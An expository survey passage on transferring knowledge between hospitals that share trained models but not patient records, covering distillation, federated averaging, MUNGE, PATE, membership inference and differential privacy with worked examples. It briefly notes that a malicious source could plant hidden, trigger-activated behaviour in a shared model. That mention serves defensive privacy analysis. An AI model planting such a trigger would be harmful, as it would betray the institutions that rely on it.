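# Transferring knowledge between institutions that can share trained models but not training data, and what this protects

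## The setting: institutions that can exchange models but not records

Two hospitals both want to predict whether, in the month after discharge, a patient will stay away, return for a planned visit or return as an emergency. Each has a few thousand patient records, which is too few to train a good predictor, and neither may give its records to the other. They may share the predictors they have trained. Researchers have developed methods for this situation, mostly under the names knowledge distillation and federated learning. In all of them, something derived from one institution's records helps another institution improve its model, while the records stay where they are.

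Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017), in *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, gave several reasons why institutions keep records apart: legal and ethical barriers, the large size of medical images, and the value of patient data, which a hospital might prefer to keep. A trained model takes far less storage and, they wrote, "does not contain any individually-identifiable patient information". That last claim was an assumption that researchers have since tested. The legal pressure has not eased. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, a review of 51 studies, cite privacy statutes in the European Union, the United States, Brazil and China, and note that breaches exposed more than 133 million healthcare records in 2023.

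Chang and colleagues also measured how much hospitals could gain by cooperating. They split photographs of the retina at random among four simulated institutions, with 1,500 patients each, and trained neural networks to tell healthy eyes from eyes with diabetic damage. Networks trained at a single institution classified 56.3% of the test images correctly on average, compared with 78.7% for a network trained on all 6,000 patients. Averaging the outputs of the four separate networks gave only 60.0%. Passing one network from institution to institution gave 68.1% with a single stop at each, and 77.3% with repeated rounds. Repeated rounds therefore achieved nearly all the benefit of pooling the data, while averaging outputs achieved very little of it. The test conditions were favorable, however, because random subsets of one image collection resemble each other more than data from different hospitals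 do.

### One exchange, step by step

We call the first hospital the source institution and the second the receiving institution. A record is one real entry in a hospital's private data, such as one patient's row. The quantities in that row (age, blood pressure, a laboratory value) are its features, and the outcome to predict is its label. A model is a function that takes the features and returns a probability for each possible outcome. Its weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine the function.

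The source institution trains a model on its records in small batches. For each batch, it measures how much probability the model assigned to the true labels, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability. After many passes through the records, it sends the trained model to the receiving institution.

The receiving institution now needs inputs to run through the model. It can use its own patients' records, including those with no recorded outcome, or make synthetic instances, which are artificial inputs that a procedure or model generates without copying any real record. It runs the received model, called the teacher, on these inputs and keeps the outputs as labels. It then trains its own model, called the student, on the newly labelled inputs, usually together with its own labelled records. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs on a chosen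 set of inputs is called distillation.

A received model reflects the source's patients and equipment. Using it unchanged is sometimes good enough, but this ignores the receiving institution's own evidence. Retraining combines that evidence with what the received model learned. It also lets the receiving institution choose a different kind of model, perhaps a smaller one that runs on the ward's computers.

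With more than two hospitals, the receiving institution may hold several teachers. It can combine them into an ensemble by averaging their probabilities or taking a vote. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained ten speech-recognition networks, averaged their predictions, and distilled the average into one network of the original size. A single ordinary network got 58.9% of short sound segments right, the ensemble 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network kept most of the ensemble's improvement, but all ten teachers had learned from the same recordings, and hospitals that cannot share records cannot train their teachers on the same data.

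### Soft labels and the distillation loss

A teacher model can output either a hard label, which is only the most probable class, or a soft label, which gives the probabilities of all the classes. Soft labels carry much more information.

Before a network outputs probabilities it computes one score per class. The softmax formula converts scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

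T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the source hospital's model gives a patient the scores 4 for no return, 2 for a planned visit and 0 for an emergency. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2 the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the soft label 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Another patient with scores 4, 0 and 2 would get the same hard label, "no return", but with the last two probabilities swapped. A student model could learn from the soft label that this second patient looks more like an emergency case. Raising the temperature makes such differences large enough to affect training.

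The student's objective usually has two parts. In the form that Freire and colleagues give, with slightly different symbols, it is

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, q₁) + α · T² · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the teacher's soft label at temperature T, q is the student's output at the same temperature, and q₁ is the student's output at temperature 1. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true label y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when student and teacher agree and grows as their outputs diverge. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. A synthetic instance has no true label, so α is 1 and the student learns only from the teacher's soft label.

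In the same example, suppose the student's scores for the first patient are 2, 2 and 0. At T = 2 its probabilities are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, and the divergence from the teacher is about 0.12. The next training step raises the student's score for "no return" and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the gap between q and p. Hinton and colleagues showed that the training signal from soft labels shrinks roughly as 1/T². The factor T² offsets this, so that changing the temperature does not also change the balance between the two parts.

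"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment that is relevant to hospitals with different patients. The researchers distilled a network that reads handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training inputs. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3", it misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. This could help a receiving hospital, because its student may learn something about a disease that none of its own patients have. It is also a privacy concern, because a student can reveal more than is visible in its training inputs.

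### Four things an institution can send

When a source institution shares a model, it can choose what to send, and that choice determines what the receiving institution can do. Much of the literature treats "sharing a model" as a single act and does not distinguish between these options.

Sending the weights gives away the most. The receiving institution can run the model on any input, as often as it likes, inspect its internal values, and continue training it. It can also start from random noise and adjust it until the model confidently assigns it to a given class. Distillation that uses these synthetic inputs and no real data is called data-free distillation.

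The source can keep the weights and send only predictions. Both sides then need a set of inputs that everyone may see, called proxy data, and the source sends its soft label for each. The two models can have different designs, and the message can be smaller than the weights. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit-reading network with 1,663,370 weights. That network's predictions for 10,000 proxy inputs in ten classes would be 100,000 numbers. However, the receiving institution learns how the teacher behaves only on those inputs. If they look nothing like its patients' data, the labels will be of little use. For rare diseases, suitable public data may not exist.

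A generator, a model that turns random noise into synthetic instances, removes the need for proxy data. Its recipient can draw as many instances as they want, such as extra examples of an uncommon diagnosis. Some generators are very simple. *Federated Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) reviews schemes in which each participant fits a statistical distribution to its data and sends only the distribution's parameters to a server, which then draws training data from the distribution. But a generator's parameters are also fitted to private records, and Freire and colleagues warn that one common type can memorise private information unless its makers take precautions.

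Finally, the source can run the generator itself and send the synthetic instances as an ordinary data file. The receiving institution can train any kind of model on the file, and a clinician can check it for impossible patients. The source can also check the file before sending it, which is hardly possible with a million weights. However, the receiving institution can't generate more instances itself.

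The line between sharing models and sharing records is not sharp. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) describes a scheme in which each participant compresses its images with a public network, adds up the compressed versions by class, and sends only the sums and counts to a server. The server combines the sums, adds noise, and generates synthetic images from the result. The institutions send neither models nor individual records, though the server ends up with a generator.

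### The alternative: averaging weights in repeated rounds

All of this can happen in a one-shot exchange, where each institution sends its model once. The best-known alternative takes many rounds. McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for mobile phones, under the name federated averaging. A central server sends the current weights to some or all of the participants. Each participant trains for a while on its own records, starting from those weights, and sends back the changed version. The server then takes a weighted average,

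wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

where wᵏₜ₊₁ stands for the weights that participant k returns, nₖ for its number of records and n for the total over the participants in that round. If one hospital has 6,000 records and the other 2,000, the first counts for three quarters. A weight that came back as 0.8 from the first and 0.4 from the second becomes 0.7. The server sends out the average and the next round begins.

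Averaging models' weights works better when the models share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was much worse than either network when the two had begun from different random weights, but clearly better than both when they had begun from the same ones. This is probably because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging position by position mixes unrelated quantities. Two hospitals that trained their models independently would have begun from different weights. Averaging also requires the models to have identical designs. Distillation doesn't require a shared start or a shared design, because it compares only the models' outputs.

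Freire and colleagues distinguish federations of devices, such as phones, from federations of institutions, such as hospitals. Device federations have thousands to billions of members, while institutional ones have from two to about a hundred, each holding more data and facing stricter regulation. Such institutions can do a lot of computing. Legal review before each new release is more likely to be the obstacle, which is one argument for sharing only once. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, defines its subject by this single round of communication.

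### What there is to protect

"Privacy" covers several different wishes in this setting, and a method can satisfy one while doing nothing for another.

- The raw records. Nobody should be able to reconstruct a patient's row from what the source sent. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call the recovery of individual training examples data extraction, and separate it from model inversion, which recovers only the general look of a class.
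- The fact that a person is among the records. If the source trained its model on patients of an HIV clinic, then knowing that a neighbour's record was in the training data amounts to knowing the diagnosis, even if the record itself stays hidden.
- Facts about the whole dataset. A hospital may not want a competitor to learn its death rate or the share of its patients who are uninsured. Carlini and colleagues' term for this is property inference, and no individual need be identifiable for it to do harm.
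- The model's commercial value. Collecting and labelling records is expensive, and a recipient can copy weights or pass them on. Holding the weights back helps only in part, since distillation is itself a way of copying a model from its answers.
- The receiving institution's own model. A bad teacher can make a student worse, and a malicious source could plant behaviour that nobody notices until a particular input triggers it.

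The first four concern the sender, and the last concerns the receiver. The last is easy to forget because the receiving institution shares nothing and so seems to run no risk.

### Membership inference and how to score it

Most tests of these methods concern the second wish. Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues define it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random set of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to show an attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and collect other data from the same population, and then has to say which kind of record it is. Training pushes a model towards the right answer on the records it was trained on, so the simplest strategy is to look for unusually confident correct answers, which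 suggest membership. In general, an attack computes a score for each record and answers "member" when the score passes a threshold.

Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to explain why average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's success. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but attack A completely exposes one person in a thousand, while attack B is useless in practice because none of its individual verdicts can be trusted.

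They therefore recommend setting the threshold high enough that the attack rarely flags a non-member, then counting how many members it still finds. The true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives is the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At this false-positive rate, random guessing flags ten of each. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% flags 500 members and ten non-members, so 98% of the records it flags are members, although it misses 95% of all members. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes such attacks as the standard tool for privacy audits and also treats a low false-positive rate as the central practical requirement.

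The figure depends on whom the attacker tests. If an attacker tests a city of a million people, of whom 1,000 were patients, the same attack finds 50 patients and wrongly accuses about 1,000 others. If the attacker starts with a short list of likely patients, a much larger share of the accusations will be correct.

### Differential privacy

A failed attack proves little, because someone may later find a better one. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit that holds against every attack. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a table of hospital admissions. When an analyst asks for a statistic, the hospital makes its answer partly random so that it hardly depends on whether any one row is in the table. For a count, which one patient can change by at most 1, the hospital adds noise with a typical size of about 1/ε. For a model, it can add noise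 during training.

Formally, let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something: a number, a model or a set of synthetic instances. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A single record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. A common relaxation adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side to allow for very unlikely failures.

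The inequality limits how well membership inference can work. If S is the set of outputs on which an attacker would say "member", the true-positive rate cannot exceed exp(ε) times the false-positive rate. With false positives at 0.1%, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members at ε = 1, or 14.8% at ε = 5. At ε = 10 the bound is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually choose values below 1 for simple statistics and accept up to 10 in deep learning, so privacy budgets in practice can give much weaker guarantees than ε = 1.

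The definition of differential privacy also deliberately excludes some harms. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but differential privacy does not count this as a leak because the premium would have risen just as much if the smoker had not taken part. The guarantee therefore does little to hide facts about a whole dataset, and it does nothing to preserve a model's commercial value.

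The privacy guarantee depends heavily on what counts as one record. If each admission is a record, a patient with four admissions has only the weaker guarantee of 4ε. In the scheme of Hoefler and colleagues, two datasets are neighbours when they differ in one image of the same class. The basic guarantee therefore protects the contents of the image but not its class label, which in a hospital is often the diagnosis. The researchers also outline an extension that protects the label.

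Two rules make the definition practical. One is composition, which covers repeated releases. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer who receives a running count of employees in cancer treatment. The count is harmless on any one day, but if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns that person's diagnosis. Adding noise to each count prevents this, but the privacy loss accumulates. Independent releases with budgets ε₁, ε₂ and so on together satisfy differential privacy with ε equal to their sum, because each release can shift the odds by at most a factor of exp(εⱼ) and these factors multiply. Twenty rounds of federated averaging at ε = 0.5 each therefore add up to 10, compared with 0.5 for a one-shot exchange. Steinke also proves a tighter bound for long series. For a hundred releases at 0.1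 each, it gives a total of about 5.8 instead of 10, with δ at one in a million. Composition also applies across institutions, so when the same person has been a patient at both hospitals, the two hospitals' budgets add up for that person, even if neither hospital knows about the other's release.

The other rule, post-processing, is that no further computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, as *DPMLBench* (2023) states. If the source trained its model with differential privacy, the receiving institution may label inputs with it, generate a million synthetic instances from it and train students on them without weakening the guarantee for the source's patients. Hoefler and colleagues rely on this to draw any number of synthetic images from one noisy set of sums. The rule applies only if nobody uses the original records again, and it protects only the people whose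 data went through the noisy step. If the receiving institution also trains the student on its own patients' records and then sends it to a third hospital, those patients have no guarantee unless the receiving institution adds noise of its own.

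## Artificial instances labelled by an existing model, 1995 to 2015

Researchers began labelling artificial inputs with trained models in the 1990s. They wanted to stop neural networks from forgetting, to make them understandable, or to shrink them, and were not trying to protect privacy. In each case they had to choose which inputs to run the model on, as does an institution that receives a model without its training records.

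In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal as a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting. This happens when a network that has learned one set of examples loses them as it trains on another, because the new training changes the weights that held the earlier knowledge. Mixing the old examples in with the new ones helps, but someone has to store them. Pseudorehearsal needs only the old network. Before the new training starts, the trainer runs random inputs through the network, records its outputs, and adds these pairs to the new examples. The pairs need not resemble any old example, but they record what the old network computed for many scattered inputs, so training on them limits how far the network's behaviour can drift.

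When a hospital receives a trained network and continues training it on its own patients' records, the network may likewise lose what it learned at the source institution. Pseudorehearsal offers a substitute for that institution's records.

### A trained network as an oracle

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a sequence of tests on features that a person can follow. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms divide the training records at every test, so the lower tests rest on very few records. TREPAN avoids this by using the network to label additional, artificial instances. It considers at least 1,000 instances before choosing each test, and generates artificial ones when there are too few training records. Craven and Shavlik had already used a network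 to label artificial instances in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), where they extracted if-then rules.

TREPAN draws each feature of an artificial instance separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests higher up the branch. On a branch for patients over 60, every artificial patient is over 60. TREPAN extends the branch with the highest score first. The score is the share of instances that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those that the tree and the network label differently. A branch that 30% of instances reach, with 10% of them labelled differently, scores 0.03 and is extended before one that 5% reach, with 50% labelled differently, which scores 0.025.

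In a test on records of 303 heart-disease patients, the network classified 84.5% of test patients correctly, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a standard tree learned directly from the records 71.0%. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the patients. Both trees started from the same records, so TREPAN's improvement over the standard tree came from querying the network. TREPAN also beat the standard tree on the three other datasets, though on one the difference could have been due to chance.

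Domingos (1997), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples via Multiple Models*, extended the idea to several models. People cannot read a whole ensemble as an explanation, however accurate it is. Domingos's method, CMM, labels artificial examples with the ensemble's combined prediction and trains a single model on these and the original examples. Domingos wrote in a later article that the aim was to keep most of the ensemble's accuracy in one comprehensible model.

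### MUNGE: new rows from neighbouring rows

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, in *Model Compression* (2006), wanted to replace large ensembles with small, fast neural networks. They needed many realistic inputs for the ensemble to label, and devised a procedure called MUNGE to make them from a table of real rows. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*, sets out the steps:

1. Scale the numerical features to a common range, so that none dominates the distances, and find each row's nearest neighbour. For categorical features, count mismatches.
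2. Copy the table. For each feature of each row, decide at random, with a fixed swap probability, whether to change it.
3. If the feature is categorical, exchange the values of the row and its neighbour.
4. If the feature is numerical, with value a in the row and b in the neighbour, replace a with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation |a − b| / s. Replace b with a draw around a in the same way. The number s is the variance parameter.
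5. Save the altered copy, return to the original table and repeat until there are enough rows. Starting afresh each time keeps the rows from drifting away from the real ones.

The teacher then labels all the new rows.

Suppose the receiving hospital has the two patients below, who are nearest neighbours, and sets the swap probability to 0.5 and s to 2. All the values are invented.

| | Age | Systolic blood pressure | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Diabetes | Label |
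|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 62 | 150 | 1.2 | no | no return |
| Patient B | 70 | 138 | 1.6 | yes | emergency |
| Synthetic row | 67 | 150 | 1.5 | yes | 0.50, 0.19, 0.31 |

In the copy of patient A, age, creatinine and diabetes are randomly selected for change. The new age, 67, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 8 / 2 = 4. The new creatinine value, 1.5, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.2. Diabetes switches to "yes", and blood pressure stays at 150. Patient B's copy changes at the same time and becomes a second synthetic row.

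The hospital runs the received model on the first new row, and the model outputs probabilities of 0.50 for no return, 0.19 for a planned visit and 0.31 for an emergency. The hospital adds the row to its training set with these three numbers as the label. Its own records contained one patient who stayed away and one who came back as an emergency, but didn't show where between them the risk rises. The label supplies an estimate based on thousands of patients at the source.

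MUNGE changes a categorical feature only where the two neighbours differ, so a male patient whose nearest neighbour is also male stays male. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a programmer's account with code, describes the output as very sensitive to the method's two settings, the swap probability and s. With four features and a swap probability of 0.2, a row has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being unchanged after its own turn. With a high swap probability and a large s, it becomes nearly a copy of its neighbour. Such rows do no harm while they stay inside the hospital that made them, but a hospital that sent them elsewhere could be sending real patients' records.

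### Why invented inputs can help

Invented patients can improve a student model even though nobody knows what would have happened to them. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) explain in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* that the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's function, and the teacher can compute the exact value of that function for any input. A model trained in the ordinary way has to learn the true relation between inputs and outcomes, which nobody can look up for an invented input.

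The experiment used small photographs and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data. The student classified 66.2% of test images correctly when it trained alone, 71.5% when it imitated the teacher on the teacher's own training images, and 76.7% when most of the images came from the GAN. The teacher scored 78.1%. Without a teacher, the same mixtures of real and GAN images lowered the student's accuracy.

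Part of the gain came from inputs that were new to the teacher. The teachers in this experiment classified every training image correctly, and they produced more confident outputs for those images than for new ones. A receiving hospital's patients are usually new to the teacher, so the teacher's labels for them are less likely to be overconfident.

### Where the instances should lie

Buciluă and colleagues compared MUNGE with two other ways of making inputs. One drew every feature at random from its full range, and the other sampled from a naive Bayes estimate of the data's distribution. MUNGE produced the best students. Bodensteiner attributes the random method's failure to the many completely unrealistic rows it generates. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, also reports that the naive Bayes generator underperformed.

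Random filling gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose that, given a patient's other values, each feature could plausibly take any value in half of its range. A random row with four features is then plausible one time in 16, and a row with 20 features about one time in a million. The student would train almost entirely on the teacher's labels for patients who cannot exist, such as a four-year-old with forty years of smoking. The teacher may label these patients with high confidence, but the labels are unreliable because no training record constrained its output for such cases.

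The most useful instances to label lie near the teacher's decision boundary, where its two most probable classes are almost tied, because these labels help the student place its own boundary. Another label changes very little if it falls deep inside a region where student and teacher already agree. But if all the instances lay near the boundary, the student would learn little about ordinary patients, who will be its most common cases.

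Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, give a bound that separates the number of instances from their placing. Let P be the distribution of real inputs, Q the distribution of synthetic ones and m the number of synthetic instances. With probability at least 1 − δ,

disagreement on P ≤ disagreement on the m instances + √((V − log δ) / m) + ‖P − Q‖₁

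Disagreement is the average gap between student and teacher, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V reflects how flexible the student is. Quadrupling m halves the middle term. The last term measures how far the synthetic distribution is from the real one, and adding instances does not reduce it. If the two distributions barely overlap, the last term approaches 2 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Bodensteiner's experiments on 19 tables fit this pattern. Increasing the number of MUNGE rows from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced the student's error on 18 of them, while adding more rows beyond 100,000 usually changed it by less than one percentage point. On one table the student still misclassified 13.1% of cases after a million rows, compared with 5.4% for the teacher. The artificial rows may have been poorly placed, or the student may have been unable to represent the teacher's function. In the main comparison,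 which used 100,000 rows, students did better on all 19 tables than networks trained directly on the original records. On 583 records of liver patients, the directly trained network misclassified 32.8%, while the student and teacher each misclassified 28.6%.

Fakoor and colleagues compared ways of making rows on 30 datasets, with up to ten synthetic rows for every original one. The teachers were large ensembles. For the classification tasks, the average accuracies were:

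| What the student trained on | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 82.85% | 80.80% |
| Original records, relabelled by the teacher | 83.89% | 81.39% |
| Added GAN rows, soft labels | 83.17% | 82.26% |
| Added MUNGE rows, hard labels | 83.57% | 81.04% |
| Added MUNGE rows, soft labels | 83.72% | 82.80% |
| Added rows from Fakoor and colleagues' method | 84.21% | 82.88% |
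| The teacher itself | 84.40% | 83.84% |

MUNGE did better than the GAN even though it has no generator to train. With two classes, however, its small advantage over the original records could have been chance. Fakoor and colleagues' own method also starts from real rows, but redraws each feature using a network that predicts it from the others. One round of redrawing gave the accuracies in the table. Ten rounds moved the rows further from the real ones and lowered the accuracies to 83.74% and 82.64%.

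Generators that must learn a whole distribution have particular trouble with small tables. In a test on 200 rows of a standard dataset, *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) scores how easily a classifier can tell synthetic rows from real ones, where 0.5 means it cannot and 1 means it always can. A GAN for tables scored 0.964, worse than the 0.849 from sampling each column separately. A newer generator, TabDDPM, looked more realistic at 0.693, but a membership inference attack scored 0.761 against it and 0.518 against column sampling. On a table this small, its realism seems to have come partly from staying close to individual records. Neighbour-based methods can still do well on small datasets. On one such dataset in *XGenBoost* (2026), models trained on rows from SMOTE, which interpolates between neighbours, scored 0.975 on a standard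 accuracy measure, the same as models trained on real data. Models trained on the GAN's rows scored 0.892.

MUNGE needs real rows to start from, but a receiving hospital can use its own, so that the artificial instances resemble the patients for whom it will use the student. In the experiments above, though, the real rows came from the same table that trained the teacher. If the two hospitals' patients differ, the teacher's labels for these instances may be poor. Fakoor and colleagues' bound does not cover that risk, because it concerns the student's agreement with the teacher rather than whether the labels are correct. A hospital with no suitable rows needs a way to make instances from the received model alone, which researchers developed later.

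### Why soft labels carry more

Later accounts disagree about what the 2006 students learned from. Bodensteiner describes hard labels, Fakoor and colleagues describe probabilities, and Hinton and colleagues describe the scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Hinton and colleagues showed in 2015 that, at high temperatures, training on the teacher's probabilities amounts to matching its scores by least squares, provided that each model's scores average zero.

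A soft label can replace many hard ones. In the worked example, the teacher gave the synthetic patient a 31% chance of an emergency return. The hospital would need hard labels from about 86 similar patients to estimate that probability with a standard error of five percentage points. The soft label provides an estimate directly, but it is only as accurate as the teacher.

Soft labels also show which wrong answers are nearly right, as with the two patients who shared the hard label "no return" but differed in their risk of an emergency. In Fakoor and colleagues' tests with MUNGE rows, soft labels raised accuracy by 1.76 percentage points when there were more than two classes but by only 0.15 when there were two, perhaps because with two classes there is only one wrong answer.

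In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, a small network trained on hard labels made 146 test errors. When it was also trained to match a larger network's soft labels, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The larger network had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the small network gained some of the benefit of that training without seeing any shifted images.

Another student model trained only on images of 7s and 8s, and misread 47.3% of all test digits. Correcting its bias towards those two answers reduced the error rate to 13.2%. But the researchers used the test results to choose the size of the correction, which a hospital with no cases of a disease could not do.

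Their speech-recognition experiment is closer to the situation of a hospital with few records. A network trained with hard labels on 3% of the recordings classified 44.5% of short sound segments correctly, and its accuracy fell sharply if training continued. When it was trained on the same 3% with soft labels from a model trained on all the recordings, it reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for a network trained on all of them. But the model that supplied the soft labels had itself been trained on that 3%, and all the recordings came from the same source, so a model from another hospital would probably help less.

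## Public data labelled by private teachers, from 2016

In the compression experiments, the same people held the training records, the teacher and the student, so it did not matter what the teacher's labels gave away. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, turned the same arrangement into a way of protecting records. They called it Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. It has four steps:

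1. The owner of the private records divides them into disjoint sets, so that every record is in exactly one set.
2. The owner trains a separate teacher on each set. The teachers can be any kind of model.
3. For each input in a collection of unlabelled public data, every teacher votes for one class. An aggregator counts the votes, adds random noise to each count, and releases only the name of the class with the highest noisy count.
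4. The owner trains a student on the public inputs with these labels, publishes the student and keeps the teachers secret.

The released label for an input x is

label(x) = argmaxⱼ { nⱼ(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

where nⱼ(x) is the number of teachers that vote for class j, and Lap(1/γ) is a random draw from the Laplace distribution, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/γ. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy.

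A patient's record is in only one teacher's training set, so it can change only one vote. The privacy analysis allows for the worst case, in which adding or removing one record switches that vote to any other class, so it needs no assumptions about how the teachers learn. A similar method from earlier in 2016, by Hamm, Cao and Belkin, gave a guarantee only for a restricted class of students. PATE's guarantee holds for any student model, even if attackers inspect its weights.

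### One vote with noise

Suppose 250 teachers vote on whether a patient in a public dataset will return as an emergency, and γ is 0.05, so the noise has an average size of 20. With two classes and a lead of Δ votes, the noise makes the losing class win with probability

(2 + γΔ) / (4 · exp(γΔ))

The table gives this probability for a lopsided vote and a close one, and shows how it changes when one teacher switches sides.

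| Vote | Lead | Chance that the losing class wins | Same chance after one teacher switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 to 25 | 200 | 0.0136% | 0.0149% |
| 130 to 120 | 10 | 37.9% | 40.2% |

In the lopsided vote, the majority label comes out more than 99.98% of the time with or without any particular patient's record, so an attacker who sees the label learns almost nothing about that patient. In the close vote, one record can shift the probabilities by more than two percentage points, so either label is weak evidence about whether the record was included. The more the teachers agree, the less a label reveals about any one patient. Labels from close votes are also the most likely to be wrong.

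Each label satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ, which is 0.1 here, however the teachers vote. Under the tighter composition rule, the total ε for 100 labels is therefore 5.8. Papernot and colleagues obtained lower totals by calculating the privacy loss for each label from the teachers' actual votes. The total fell to 2.04 for 100 labels of handwritten digits, and from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 labels of house numbers.

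The total in this accounting now depends on the teachers' votes, which depend on the private records, so publishing it exactly would leak information about those records. The 2016 figures omit the noise that would fix this, although the researchers estimated that its scale would be below 0.5 for the digits and below 1.0 for the house numbers.

### Accuracy, and the 2018 refinement

The main tests used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 250 teachers for each. A single teacher, trained on a 250th of the data, classified about 84% of digits and 83% of house numbers correctly. The noisy vote was correct for 93.2% of digits and 87.8% of house numbers. The students were more accurate than the vote, at 98.0% and 90.7%, because they also learned from unlabelled public images. The digit student had 9,000 images, of which the teachers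 labelled 100.

These public images came from the test portions of the same two collections, so they matched the private data about as closely as possible. The two privacy guarantees differ greatly. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a membership inference attack can identify at most about 0.77% of members when ε = 2.04, while ε = 8.19 sets no limit.

PATE also worked on hospital records. The researchers used 34,104 records of diabetic patients to predict whether each patient would be readmitted within 30 days. They trained 250 random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on about 136 records each, then used them to label 500 patients for the student. The student was correct for 93.9% of test patients at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.8% for a model trained without privacy protection. However, the teachers' data came from one pooled table and were not divided into separate hospitals with different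 patients.

In an experiment with 50 teachers and no noise, the researchers also gave the student soft labels, which are useful in ordinary distillation. Accuracy improved, but too little to justify the loss of privacy from revealing every class's probability.

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, made two main changes. They replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces far fewer extreme values and so overturns fewer clear majorities. They also let the aggregator withhold a label. It first adds noise to the winning class's vote count and checks whether the result passes a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. If it does, the aggregator runs the vote with less noise. If not, the student discards the input. Each check weakens the privacy guarantee somewhat, but checking avoids most of the close votes, which would weaken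 it much more.

| Task | Teachers | Version | Labels | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 250 | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Digits | 250 | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 250 | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 250 | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Printed characters | 5,000 | 2016 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
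| Printed characters | 5,000 | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The printed characters were a harder test, with 150 classes of very unequal size and wrong labels on at least 10% of the images. A further variant, which also skipped inputs on which the student already agreed with the teachers, reached 73.2% accuracy at ε = 0.84. This required 65 million private images, or 13,000 for each of 5,000 teachers.

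### What the guarantee requires

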